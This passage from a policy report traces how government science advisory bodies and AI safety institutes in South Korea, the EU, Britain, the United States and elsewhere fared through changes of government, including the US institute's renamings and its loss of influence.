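These bodies had a basis in statute, and each major change needed new legislation. Presidents still got it, usually as part of a wider reorganization of ministries. Lee's commission had a statute, staff and influence over budgets, the protections that advocates usually want for a coordination body, but it lasted only two years. Its influence over budgets may have made it more attractive to Park, who wanted a strong ministry to direct science policy.

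Moon's merger also made the advisory council responsible for coordination, so the council that survived has the same name but a broader role. His conservative successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, kept this arrangement, and in August 2023 the council approved a budget that cut the main research programmes by about 14%. The council has continued under Lee Jae-myung, a liberal who took office in June 2025.

### The European Commission replaced one adviser with seven

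José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission, promised a chief scientific adviser in 2009. The biologist Anne Glover took up the post in January 2012. It had no legal basis beyond Barroso's decision, and she had few staff.

In July 2014 Greenpeace and several other campaign groups asked the incoming president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to scrap the post. They argued that it gave one person too much influence, and objected to Glover's statements on genetically modified crops. Scientific organizations wrote to defend her. The post ended that autumn when Juncker took over. The Commission said that Glover's mandate had expired with Barroso's and that Juncker had not yet decided how he wanted to receive scientific advice.

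Critics of the decision tended to blame the campaigners, but the timing fits the Commission's account equally well. The post would continue only if the new president renewed it, so Juncker could let it lapse without giving a reason. Juncker and his predecessor came from the same centre-right political family, so party differences are unlikely to explain the decision.

In 2015 European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker created the Scientific Advice Mechanism. It has a group of seven scientists, a secretariat of Commission officials, and a network of European academies that reviews the evidence. A formal Commission decision established the group, and its members' terms don't depend on the president's. The mechanism continued when Ursula von der Leyen succeeded Juncker in 2019 and when she began a second term in 2024.

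The new design addressed the complaint about relying on one person and removed the automatic ending. But von der Leyen belongs to the same political family as Juncker and Barroso, so the mechanism has not yet operated under a president from a rival one.

### Do career staff protect a science office?

Britain's chief scientific adviser is the best evidence that the same patterns can appear in other countries. The adviser usually comes from a university rather than the career civil service, but holds a civil service post and works with a permanent staff. When the government changes, nobody has to reappoint the adviser or rebuild the office. The new prime minister also has less reason to see the adviser as a predecessor's ally. OSTP's statute protects the office in a similar way, but most of OSTP's leaders and many of its borrowed staff leave when the administration changes.

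The adviser's post may instead have survived because British governments have repeatedly needed scientific advice in emergencies, including the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001, the volcanic ash cloud of 2010 and Covid-19. A prime minister who abolished the post would soon have had to replace it. The British evidence can't separate the effect of permanent staff from the effect of this work, because the office has had both for most of its history.

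Johnson's science council is a more useful comparison. Civil servants ran its secretariat, but Truss still dropped the council. Having permanent staff probably made it easier for Sunak to restart it a few weeks later, because the people who prepared its papers were still in government. An American council that loses its director and borrowed staff takes longer to recover.

Carty's experience in Canada shows that civil service status is not enough to protect an adviser's office when the adviser loses access to the leader. He kept his title for two years after his office moved, but the government didn't consult him. The office had little current work left when Harper closed it.

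The Swedish results also suggest that a new government may reorganize an agency to remove a fixed-term official it sees as its opponents' choice. A science adviser with a protected term would therefore be safer in a country such as Britain, where both parties have largely accepted the appointment as neutral, than in the United States, where presidents expect to choose their own adviser.

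## How did the US AI Safety Institute get through a change of party?

Donald Trump's administration has kept the US AI Safety Institute, renamed it twice and begun to draw its leaders towards the White House. Joe Biden's administration created the institute in 2023, and no statute has ever authorized it. It still tests advanced AI models for the Commerce Department, but it has had no permanent director since July 2026, and its tests seem to have had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about AI.

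### Who created it?

The United States announced the institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that researches measurement and helps industry write technical standards.

Press accounts disagree about the institute's legal origin. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) credits an executive order that Biden signed in 2023. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that the Commerce Department created it that November at Biden's direction. Later events support Mitchell's account, since the institute carried on after Trump revoked Biden's AI order as soon as he returned to office in January 2025, as Meyer noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of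 standards agency* (2025).

Like the Minerals Management Service, the institute therefore existed by a department head's decision. Its history suggests one reason why agencies created this way outlasted those created by executive order in Carpenter and Lewis's data. A new president can cancel dozens of a predecessor's orders at once, but doing so doesn't abolish an office that a secretary set up separately.

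The protection was thin, because a new secretary could still have closed the institute.

### The first months of 2025

The institute came close to losing most of its staff within weeks of the handover, though no one had announced a decision to close it. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's founding director, announced her departure in early February. Vice President JD Vance then called for less regulation at an international AI summit in Paris. The institute did not take part, although the Biden administration had launched it at the first of these summits.

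On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would target workers on probation, which typically lasts a year for federal employees. Because the institute was fifteen months old, most of its staff were still on probation. Meyer thought the cuts might end the institute.

The dismissals mostly missed the institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* describes it as "narrowly dodging" Elon Musk's DOGE cuts. It is unclear who spared it, but the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have. At his confirmation hearing in January, he had praised NIST's scientists, singled out their understanding of AI, and said he wanted the United States to set AI standards for the rest of the world to follow. He took over the department the same week the reports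 appeared. But he would have had very little time to intervene, and no public record connects him to the decision.

### What changed in June 2025?

In May the administration was planning to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. In an early draft of the press release, its responsibilities were largely unchanged. On 3 June, Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

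Lutnick's statement was harsher than the changes. He said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The institute never had the power to limit anyone. Companies gave it their models voluntarily and could ignore its findings, and this is still the case.

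| | AI Safety Institute | After June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent agency | NIST | NIST |
| Main work | Guidelines and tests of new models | Guidelines and tests of new models |
| Risks it emphasizes | Risks from AI models in general, including AI-generated content that people mistake for real | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hidden flaws or foreign influence in rivals' models |
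| Work abroad | Common approaches with allied countries | Resisting foreign rules that burden American companies, and leading on international standards |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |

The largest change was in the range of risks the centre covers. In 2024 Kelly had spoken of watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* does not include that work in its current list of the centre's tasks. It limits the centre's evaluations to "demonstrable risks" and names the three kinds of attack in the table. Comparing American models with foreign ones is now a separate task. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that reported security weaknesses in several models from the Chinese company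 DeepSeek.

The testing itself grew. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, and the Commerce Department renegotiated both to match Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. xAI, which Musk founded, had declined to help the institute with its guidelines under Biden, so its agreement is a small sign of how much the politics had changed.

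According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let the government examine models before release, often with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can find out what the models can do. Staff from other agencies can take part and comment through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can be classified. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

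### How large is it?

The centre is small. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the news site Transformer, puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of the $10 million that the centre borrowed from a government technology fund and is spending over two years. By that count, the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

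The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. Even so, Transformer reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. The team includes Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow their developers' intentions.

Congress provides the $10 million but has not written the centre's duties into law. Lutnick could therefore rewrite the institute's tasks in a press release. The US Digital Service also had funding from Congress but no duties set in law when Trump took it over for DOGE in January 2025.

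### Three leaders in four months

The administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre in April 2026, and removed him after four days. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had been asked to resign. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the White House's hostility to Anthropic. The government had named Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

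His replacement, Chris Fall, was a safer choice for a Republican administration. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had also worked at OSTP. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, became the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

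One practical benefit of belonging to a larger agency is that NIST could supply an acting head for the centre from its own leadership, whereas the space council had nobody left to run it after it lost its staff. However, a man who also runs an agency of thousands cannot give the centre much time.

### Did the centre's findings matter?

The centre had expertise in 2026, but other officials made the decisions. In early summer the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that the centre was "only peripherally involved" in these decisions. It seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the company took it offline, and someone briefed Fall on what the model could do. But the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to Trump, including the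 treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Transformer also points out that the safety documents for these models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from the American centre. This is weaker evidence, because the American centre does some of its testing in classified settings and had just lost permission to publish, so it may well have found problems that the companies could not mention.

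Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), shows CAISI's standing more clearly, and does not mention the centre. It set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks, and a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to the most capable ones. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian networks in charge. They must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, about the design. The NSA's director then decides which models the scheme covers, and the order does not list the Commerce Department among those to consult on that decision.

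A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that the centre was already doing. According to the same report, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes, the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The reported reason was fear that people could use the newest models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

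The centre has stopped publishing only some of its work. The Associated Press wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research", but NIST's list of the centre's news includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, published in June and August 2026. The list also includes joint work with the British institute, guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. Judging by that list, the centre no longer reports publicly on the leading American models, which matter most to the public and are the most awkward for the government to criticize.

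### How did it become CAISSI?

The second renaming had nothing to do with the centre's work. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directed every department and agency to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order left the existing legal definitions of AI alone, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

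NIST adopted the new term quickly. Its general page on AI, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), has a modification date of 30 September, the day after the order. By 12 October news agencies were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A simple substitution would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation, so whoever chose the name evidently wanted to keep the familiar pronunciation. Some other parts of the government were still using the old term in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

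In 2025 a secretary renamed one institute and revised its mission at the same time. The 2026 name change came from a president changing a word across the whole government, and the centre's stated tasks stayed almost exactly the same, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Who does it answer to now?

The centre formally answers to NIST and the commerce secretary, but two White House officials have had a growing say since about April 2026, when Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, to manage it jointly with him. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

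On 8 November the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages, or the administration may have settled for less than the October plan. Neither report shows that the centre has legally left NIST.

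Critics told ABC News that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought being closer to Trump would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The centre had little influence over the summer's decisions partly because its leaders were several levels below the people making them, and a report that goes directly to Kratsios is more likely to influence them. But he and Cairncross also have policies to defend, and Cairncross had already helped stop the centre from publishing.

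OSTP took over the space council's work less than a year earlier, also with a promise of better coordination. Unlike the centre, the space council had only a small staff and no laboratory to support it. If the three officials leave Commerce for good, most of the centre's testers will presumably stay at NIST while their leaders work elsewhere.

### Scoring the institute

On the five measures of survival, the institute has done well on some and badly on others.

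| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Has it survived? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Still a Commerce Department body within NIST, with no statute | Yes |
| Activity | Tests models and issues guidance, but has apparently stopped publishing reviews of leading American models | Yes, but less publicly |
| Name | Changed in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026 | No |
| Function | Voluntary testing continues, with a narrower list of risks | Mostly |
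| Capacity | About $15 million for the year, some departures and an acting director | Partly |

The first row involves a technicality. NIST's website now says the institute was "re-established" in 2025, which could mean that Lutnick closed one body and opened another, although the work continued without a gap. At the time, NIST (2025) called the change a reform and said that the centre would continue to operate within the agency.

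The institute has survived under Lewis's definition of an ending, but it has ended twice in two years under Greasley and Hanretty's, which counts renamings as endings.

### Why is it still there?

Chance could explain much of the institute's survival. Suppose its yearly risk of ending was four times Lewis's average of 3.9%, because it had no statute and faced a hostile president with a friendly Congress. It would still have had a 73% chance of lasting from January 2025 to December 2026. The multiple of four is only a guess, but even at that rate, one office's survival for less than two years under Trump needs no special explanation. The February dismissals also suggest that chance played a part, since they could easily have gone the other way.

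Being housed in NIST, a career agency, helped the institute in January 2025, when Trump was cancelling Biden's orders, and again in July 2026, when the centre needed an acting head. Most of NIST's staff are scientists and engineers who stay when the president changes, so the institute could lose its director and keep working. OSTP gives the National Science and Technology Council the same kind of support. However, being part of NIST also exposed the institute to its worst danger, the dismissals aimed at new employees across the whole agency. NIST's modest rank as a research agency may also explain why the centre had so little influence on the decisions about Mythos and GPT 5.6.

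Axios reported in May 2025 that both Republicans and Democrats saw the institute as important. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who had helped lead a bipartisan task force on AI, began work on a bill to write it into law. At a hearing in early 2026, he said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk. Kratsios agreed that the centre should be written into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, a much narrower role than it had at the time.

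Republican support also had limits once the White House had decided. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios defending the centre's record on Chinese models and asking them to let it publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Members of Congress were still asking about the missing reports in August. The support probably made closing the centre seem more trouble than it was worth, but it did not give the centre any control over its own work.

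AI companies have reasons to want a government tester, which gives them expert help in finding dangerous weaknesses and one office to deal with instead of several. OpenAI called for a stronger centre in the week of Trump's June order. But most of the evidence of industry demand comes from 2026, well after the institute had escaped closure. In February 2025, the people who defended it in Meyer's article came from advocacy groups, not companies. Companies may have lobbied in private. On the public evidence, industry demand is a better explanation for the expansion of the centre's testing than for the institute's survival.

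**The institute's mission could be restated.** This explanation fits what Lutnick did in June 2025, when he had a real choice. The administration disliked Biden's idea of AI safety, especially anything it could call censorship. But it did not object to testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to showing that a Chinese model was less secure than an American one. Staff who had done the first kind of testing for Biden could do both for Trump. The pandemic office was established by statute, but its subject was harder to separate from Biden, and it lost its staff.

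Recasting the work as national security helped to keep the institute open under Lutnick, but a year later, in 2026, it left the institute competing with much more powerful offices. Once officials had concluded from Mythos that advanced models were a serious security problem, the NSA and the national cyber director had a stronger claim to the subject than a standards agency did. They also brought their own habits of secrecy. The space council always had similar trouble competing over military space.

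## How have AI safety institutes fared elsewhere?

The AI safety institutes of Britain, South Korea, Canada and Japan all appear to have outlasted the leaders who set them up, but none has yet faced a government that wanted to close it. Britain's institute has the fullest record, and it has gained money and influence under the party that was in opposition when it began.

| Country | Created | Change since | Legal basis | Host |
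|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023, Conservatives | Labour government from July 2024, new Labour prime minister in 2026 | Government decision | Science department, then the Cabinet Office |
| South Korea | November 2024, conservative president | Liberal president from June 2025 | Statute, in force since January 2026 | A public electronics research institute |
| Canada | November 2024, Liberals | New Liberal prime minister from March 2025 | Government decision | Industry department |
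| Japan | February 2024, Liberal Democrats | New Liberal Democratic prime ministers from October 2024 and October 2025 | Government decision | A public information technology agency |

### Britain's institute began as a taskforce

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The taskforce's researchers formed the core of the new body, and its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, went to policy teams in the department.

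According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would test whether models could help people cause harm, how well safeguards worked, and whether people might lose control of advanced systems. It would also study effects on society, including biased outputs and damage to democracy. The institute was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe or decide whether a company could release one. It needed the companies' cooperation to get access to their models.

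Sunak's government promised to keep funding the institute at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Sunak lost power eight months later, and the promise could not bind his successor.

### Labour wanted more of it

The law firm Linklaters noted that Labour had campaigned in 2024 on binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The new ministers therefore had a use for a body that understood those models. This made the July 2024 change of government a fairly easy test for the UK institute, much easier than the one the US institute faced when Donald Trump returned to office.

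The main change came on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". That is only partly right, because bias and discrimination had been on the institute's original list of things to test, and Kyle now left them to other parts of his department. The institute kept the rest of the list. Kyle still treated loss of control as a serious possibility, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

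The institute also took on more work. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including the making of child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's laboratory on the risks of advanced models.

Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the United States did, and narrowed the institute's work in much the same way. A change of party doesn't explain this well, since Labour had already run the institute for seven months under the old name. Kyle announced the new name days after the Paris summit at which JD Vance had called for less regulation, so it may have been a gesture to Washington. But Hogarth said the institute had concentrated on security from the start, and the original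 test list mostly supports that.

### Money, staff and leaders

The institute's budget was £66 million for 2025–26. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, which the department described as enough to maintain current operations. The plan cut the budget by about 9% before inflation, but it also committed a Labour government to funding the institute until 2030, as far ahead as Sunak had promised.

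Labour then announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

By that month the AI Security Institute had more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the AI minister, Narayan (2026). The institute also funds research elsewhere, which gives it supporters outside government, and it puts these grants at more than £15 million.

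The institute's leaders have also provided some continuity. Jade Leung, who helped build the institute, was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until September 2026. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete, one of the two current directors, advised Sunak on AI.

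### The institute outlived its department

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new Labour prime minister, broke up DSIT. Science went to the business department and digital services to the culture department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the AI Security Institute among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The institute's website still placed it in DSIT at the end of November.

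The American institute survived partly because its host, NIST, stayed in place. The British institute lost its parent department but moved intact, so a stable host isn't essential. A prime minister who wants a team of specialists can move it elsewhere.

Burnham clearly wanted the institute. On 30 November he read MPs parts of a letter from it, which warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. In the transcript Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he also credits Sunak with founding the institute, which he calls "a global asset". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and that Burnham is offering its expertise to other countries.

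This is a stronger position than the institute had under Sunak, but it now depends more on one person's interest. If closeness to a leader eventually hurts a body, as the New Deal data weakly suggest, the institute will face a harder test under a later prime minister who sees it as Burnham's.

### What happened to the plan for a statute?

Labour promised to give the institute a legal basis and has not done so. In November 2024, Kyle said that a bill the next year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute an arm's-length body independent of his department, according to Tech Monitor. At a hearing in December, he repeated the plan to MPs and assured developers that the testing conditions would be no stricter than before (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). The government also told a Commons committee that it would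 put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

On 3 February 2025, a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament still said that the planned law would strengthen the institute's role. Later answers were vaguer. In July, a minister was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers and replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In October, another minister answered a question about binding functions by describing the institute's research (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

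A year later the government had softened its position again but had not produced a bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, found that Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

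The missing statute has done the institute's survival no visible harm. It has kept its budget, grown in standing and changed departments without one.

The institute lacks power over companies. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute can access a model before release, or that anything will be done when it and a developer disagree about the model's risks. A statute could give it that power. Kyle also wanted the institute to be independent of ministers, but it is now closer to the prime minister than it was when he proposed moving it further away.

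### South Korea put its institute into law

President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced plans for a Korean institute around Seoul's AI summit in May 2024. It opened on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district south of the capital, with 24 partner organizations from industry, universities and research, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute hosts it.

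A week later Yoon declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and on 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act, which gave the month-old institute a basis in statute. The Act covers much more than safety. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented it as a law to promote the AI industry, with support for data centres and research, as well as rules for high-impact and generative AI. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the science minister is responsible for the institute, which researches and analyses safety risks and works with other countries. A separate centre handles AI policy, and a committee under the president oversees it.

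Lee Jae-myung, a liberal, won the presidency in June 2025, and his government kept the institute's legal basis. The Act was amended and took effect in January 2026, and its Article 12 is still headed "AI Safety Institute" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Lee's government renamed the president's committee the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, but it left the safety institute alone and kept the word "safety", which Britain and the United States dropped from the names of their institutes.

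The statute probably contributed little to the institute's survival. Lee's party already held a majority in the Assembly when the Act passed, so the party backed the institute before winning the presidency. Korean presidents have also rewritten science statutes easily.

Continuity in law is also weak evidence of capacity, because a heading in a statute would look the same if the budget had halved. There is much less evidence on whether Lee's government kept the institute's director, budget and detailed tasks. The best sign of activity is that the international network of institutes has since met in Seoul.

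### Canada and Japan changed leaders, not parties

Justin Trudeau's government launched the Canadian institute in November 2024 inside the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It had promised C$50 million over five years. No statute requires the institute to exist. When Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, the funding plan had several years left to run, so the institute could continue without a new decision from him.

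Japan set up its institute in February 2024, under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. It has no statute of its own either, but its host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, is a public body with permanent staff and broader responsibilities for software and cybersecurity. Shigeru Ishiba and then Sanae Takaichi, both from Kishida's party, became prime minister while the institute was still new, and neither had campaigned against it.

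These cases add only a little evidence. Surviving a handover within a party is some sign of durability, because leaders do sometimes drop a party colleague's science body. But a small technical office inside a larger agency is less conspicuous than a cabinet council, and a new prime minister has less to gain by closing it.

### The network also lost "safety" from its name

The institutes set up an international network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mission statement, published by the Canadian government as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (ISED, 2024), committed them to advancing AI safety and helping governments understand the risks. The United States hosted the launch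 and was the network's first chair.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the international network of AI safety institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A simpler explanation is that its two most prominent members had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new name leaves out a word the Trump administration dislikes and still describes work it supports, measuring and comparing models.

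Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members that had launched the network. The United States remained a member but no longer led the group. Still, the Trump administration has left many other international bodies altogether, and the US centre has continued to publish joint work with the British institute.

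According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the network has met again in Seoul under its new name and produced a guide to good practice in testing. It is therefore not a "zombie" by Julia Gray's test, which looks at meetings and output.

### Has membership protected any institute?

There is no good evidence that membership in the international network of AI safety institutes has protected any member. The American institute came close to losing most of its staff in February 2025, three months after hosting the network's launch, and nobody involved has said that membership helped it then. The network is not based on a treaty, and the other members could not pay the American institute's staff or stop their dismissal.

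A government could also close its institute, give its seat in the network to a small team in a ministry, and remain on the membership list, because the founding statement covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. The European Commission takes part on that basis. The list is therefore only weak evidence that the Canadian and Japanese institutes are still doing the same work.

None of the four institutes has closed so far, so there are also no differences in survival for membership to explain. By December 2025, when the network changed its name, they had spent just under four years combined under new leaders. At the 3.9% yearly closure rate in Lewis's American data, the chance that all four would survive that period without any protection was about 86%.

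Membership could still help indirectly, by giving an institute work that its country's leader values. Burnham wants AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and an institute that already coordinates ten members' testing work is useful to him. But Britain probably got the coordinator's job because its institute was already the largest and best funded. A leader without such ambitions would gain less from the role and could give it up along with the institute.

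## Which executive AI offices outlasted January 2025?

Of the AI bodies in place when Joe Biden left office, only the White House AI Council ended automatically when Donald Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025. The Homeland Security Department dismissed the members of its AI board the same day, in a separate decision. Chief AI officers also had no basis in statute, but they kept most of their duties. Two bodies that Congress created at the end of Trump's first term still exist in law, though it is hard to tell how much either does.

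### What did the revocation end?

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It gave agencies a long list of tasks, set up the White House AI Council to coordinate them, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders.

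The revocation immediately ended the council and the reporting requirement because both depended on the order. It did not end what officials had set up under their own powers, such as the US AI Safety Institute and the budget office's rules for agencies' use of AI.

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to change or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy. It required the budget office to revise its AI rules within 60 days, rather than repeal them.

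### A council and a board that ended on the same day

The White House AI Council drew its members from the cabinet and the White House staff, as the NSTC does, which should have made it easy to hand over. The deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it. Stephen Miller took that post in January 2025 and would have become chair if Trump had kept the order that created the council.

Unlike the NSTC, the AI council had no permanent office supporting it and no duties assigned by Congress. It was only fifteen months old, and much of its work had been making sure agencies carried out an order that was no longer in force.

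Biden's order told the Homeland Security secretary to create the department's board, and Alejandro Mayorkas did so in April 2024 under a law that lets the secretary set up advisory committees. Its 22 original members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company. That November it published advice on using AI safely in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

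On 20 January 2025 the acting Homeland Security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. This dismissal, rather than the revocation of Biden's AI order, ended the AI board. Its ending is weak evidence of what the new administration thought of it, since nobody had to consider the board separately. The lack of a replacement is better evidence, because Trump also closed Biden's PCAST that week but created a new one the same day.

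The board's powerful members don't seem to have helped it survive, perhaps because they could get the administration's attention without it. The day after he was dismissed from the board, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stood beside Trump at the White House to announce a huge data-centre venture.

### Two bodies that Congress created

The National AI Initiative Office and the National AI Advisory Committee both have their legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act, part of the same January 2021 defence act that created the cyber director's office. The AI office, which is part of OSTP, supports the agencies' joint work on AI research and acts as a contact point for people outside government. OSTP opened it on 12 January 2021, eight days before Trump left office.

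Biden kept the office. Its founding director, the computer scientist Lynne Parker, stayed until August 2022, which is unusual for the head of a White House office after a change of party. She returned to OSTP in 2025, but by then other people were leading AI policy, and the office's part in it is hard to see. The act lets OSTP's director choose the office's head and fill some of its positions with officials on loan. Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, could therefore do the same work through his own staff and let the office exist mostly in name.

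The advisory committee is a panel of outside experts appointed by the commerce secretary. Congress exempted it from the two-year expiry that applies to PCAST, so it doesn't need renewing, but it does need members. The first members began three-year terms in spring 2022, and a secretary who didn't want the committee's advice would only have had to let those terms run out. In January 2025 the committee drafted recommendations for the incoming administration. It is unclear whether it has met since.

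The act also requires a committee of agencies to coordinate AI research, a job that Trump's first administration had given to the NSTC's select committee on AI. The government therefore still had a legal mechanism for coordination after losing the White House AI Council.

Trump's 2026 order renaming AI as "super intelligence" covers only non-statutory documents, so it can't change the office's legal name. The order defines super intelligence by citing a section of the U.S. Code, as Giella reports, and that section is the 2020 act's definition of artificial intelligence.

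### Why chief AI officers survived

In March 2024, Biden's budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer to oversee how they use AI. At least 57 had done so by that July, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies often gave the title to an official who already ran their technology or data. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), a study for a federal agency that works on administrative procedure, examines the legal basis for the posts and how agencies filled them.

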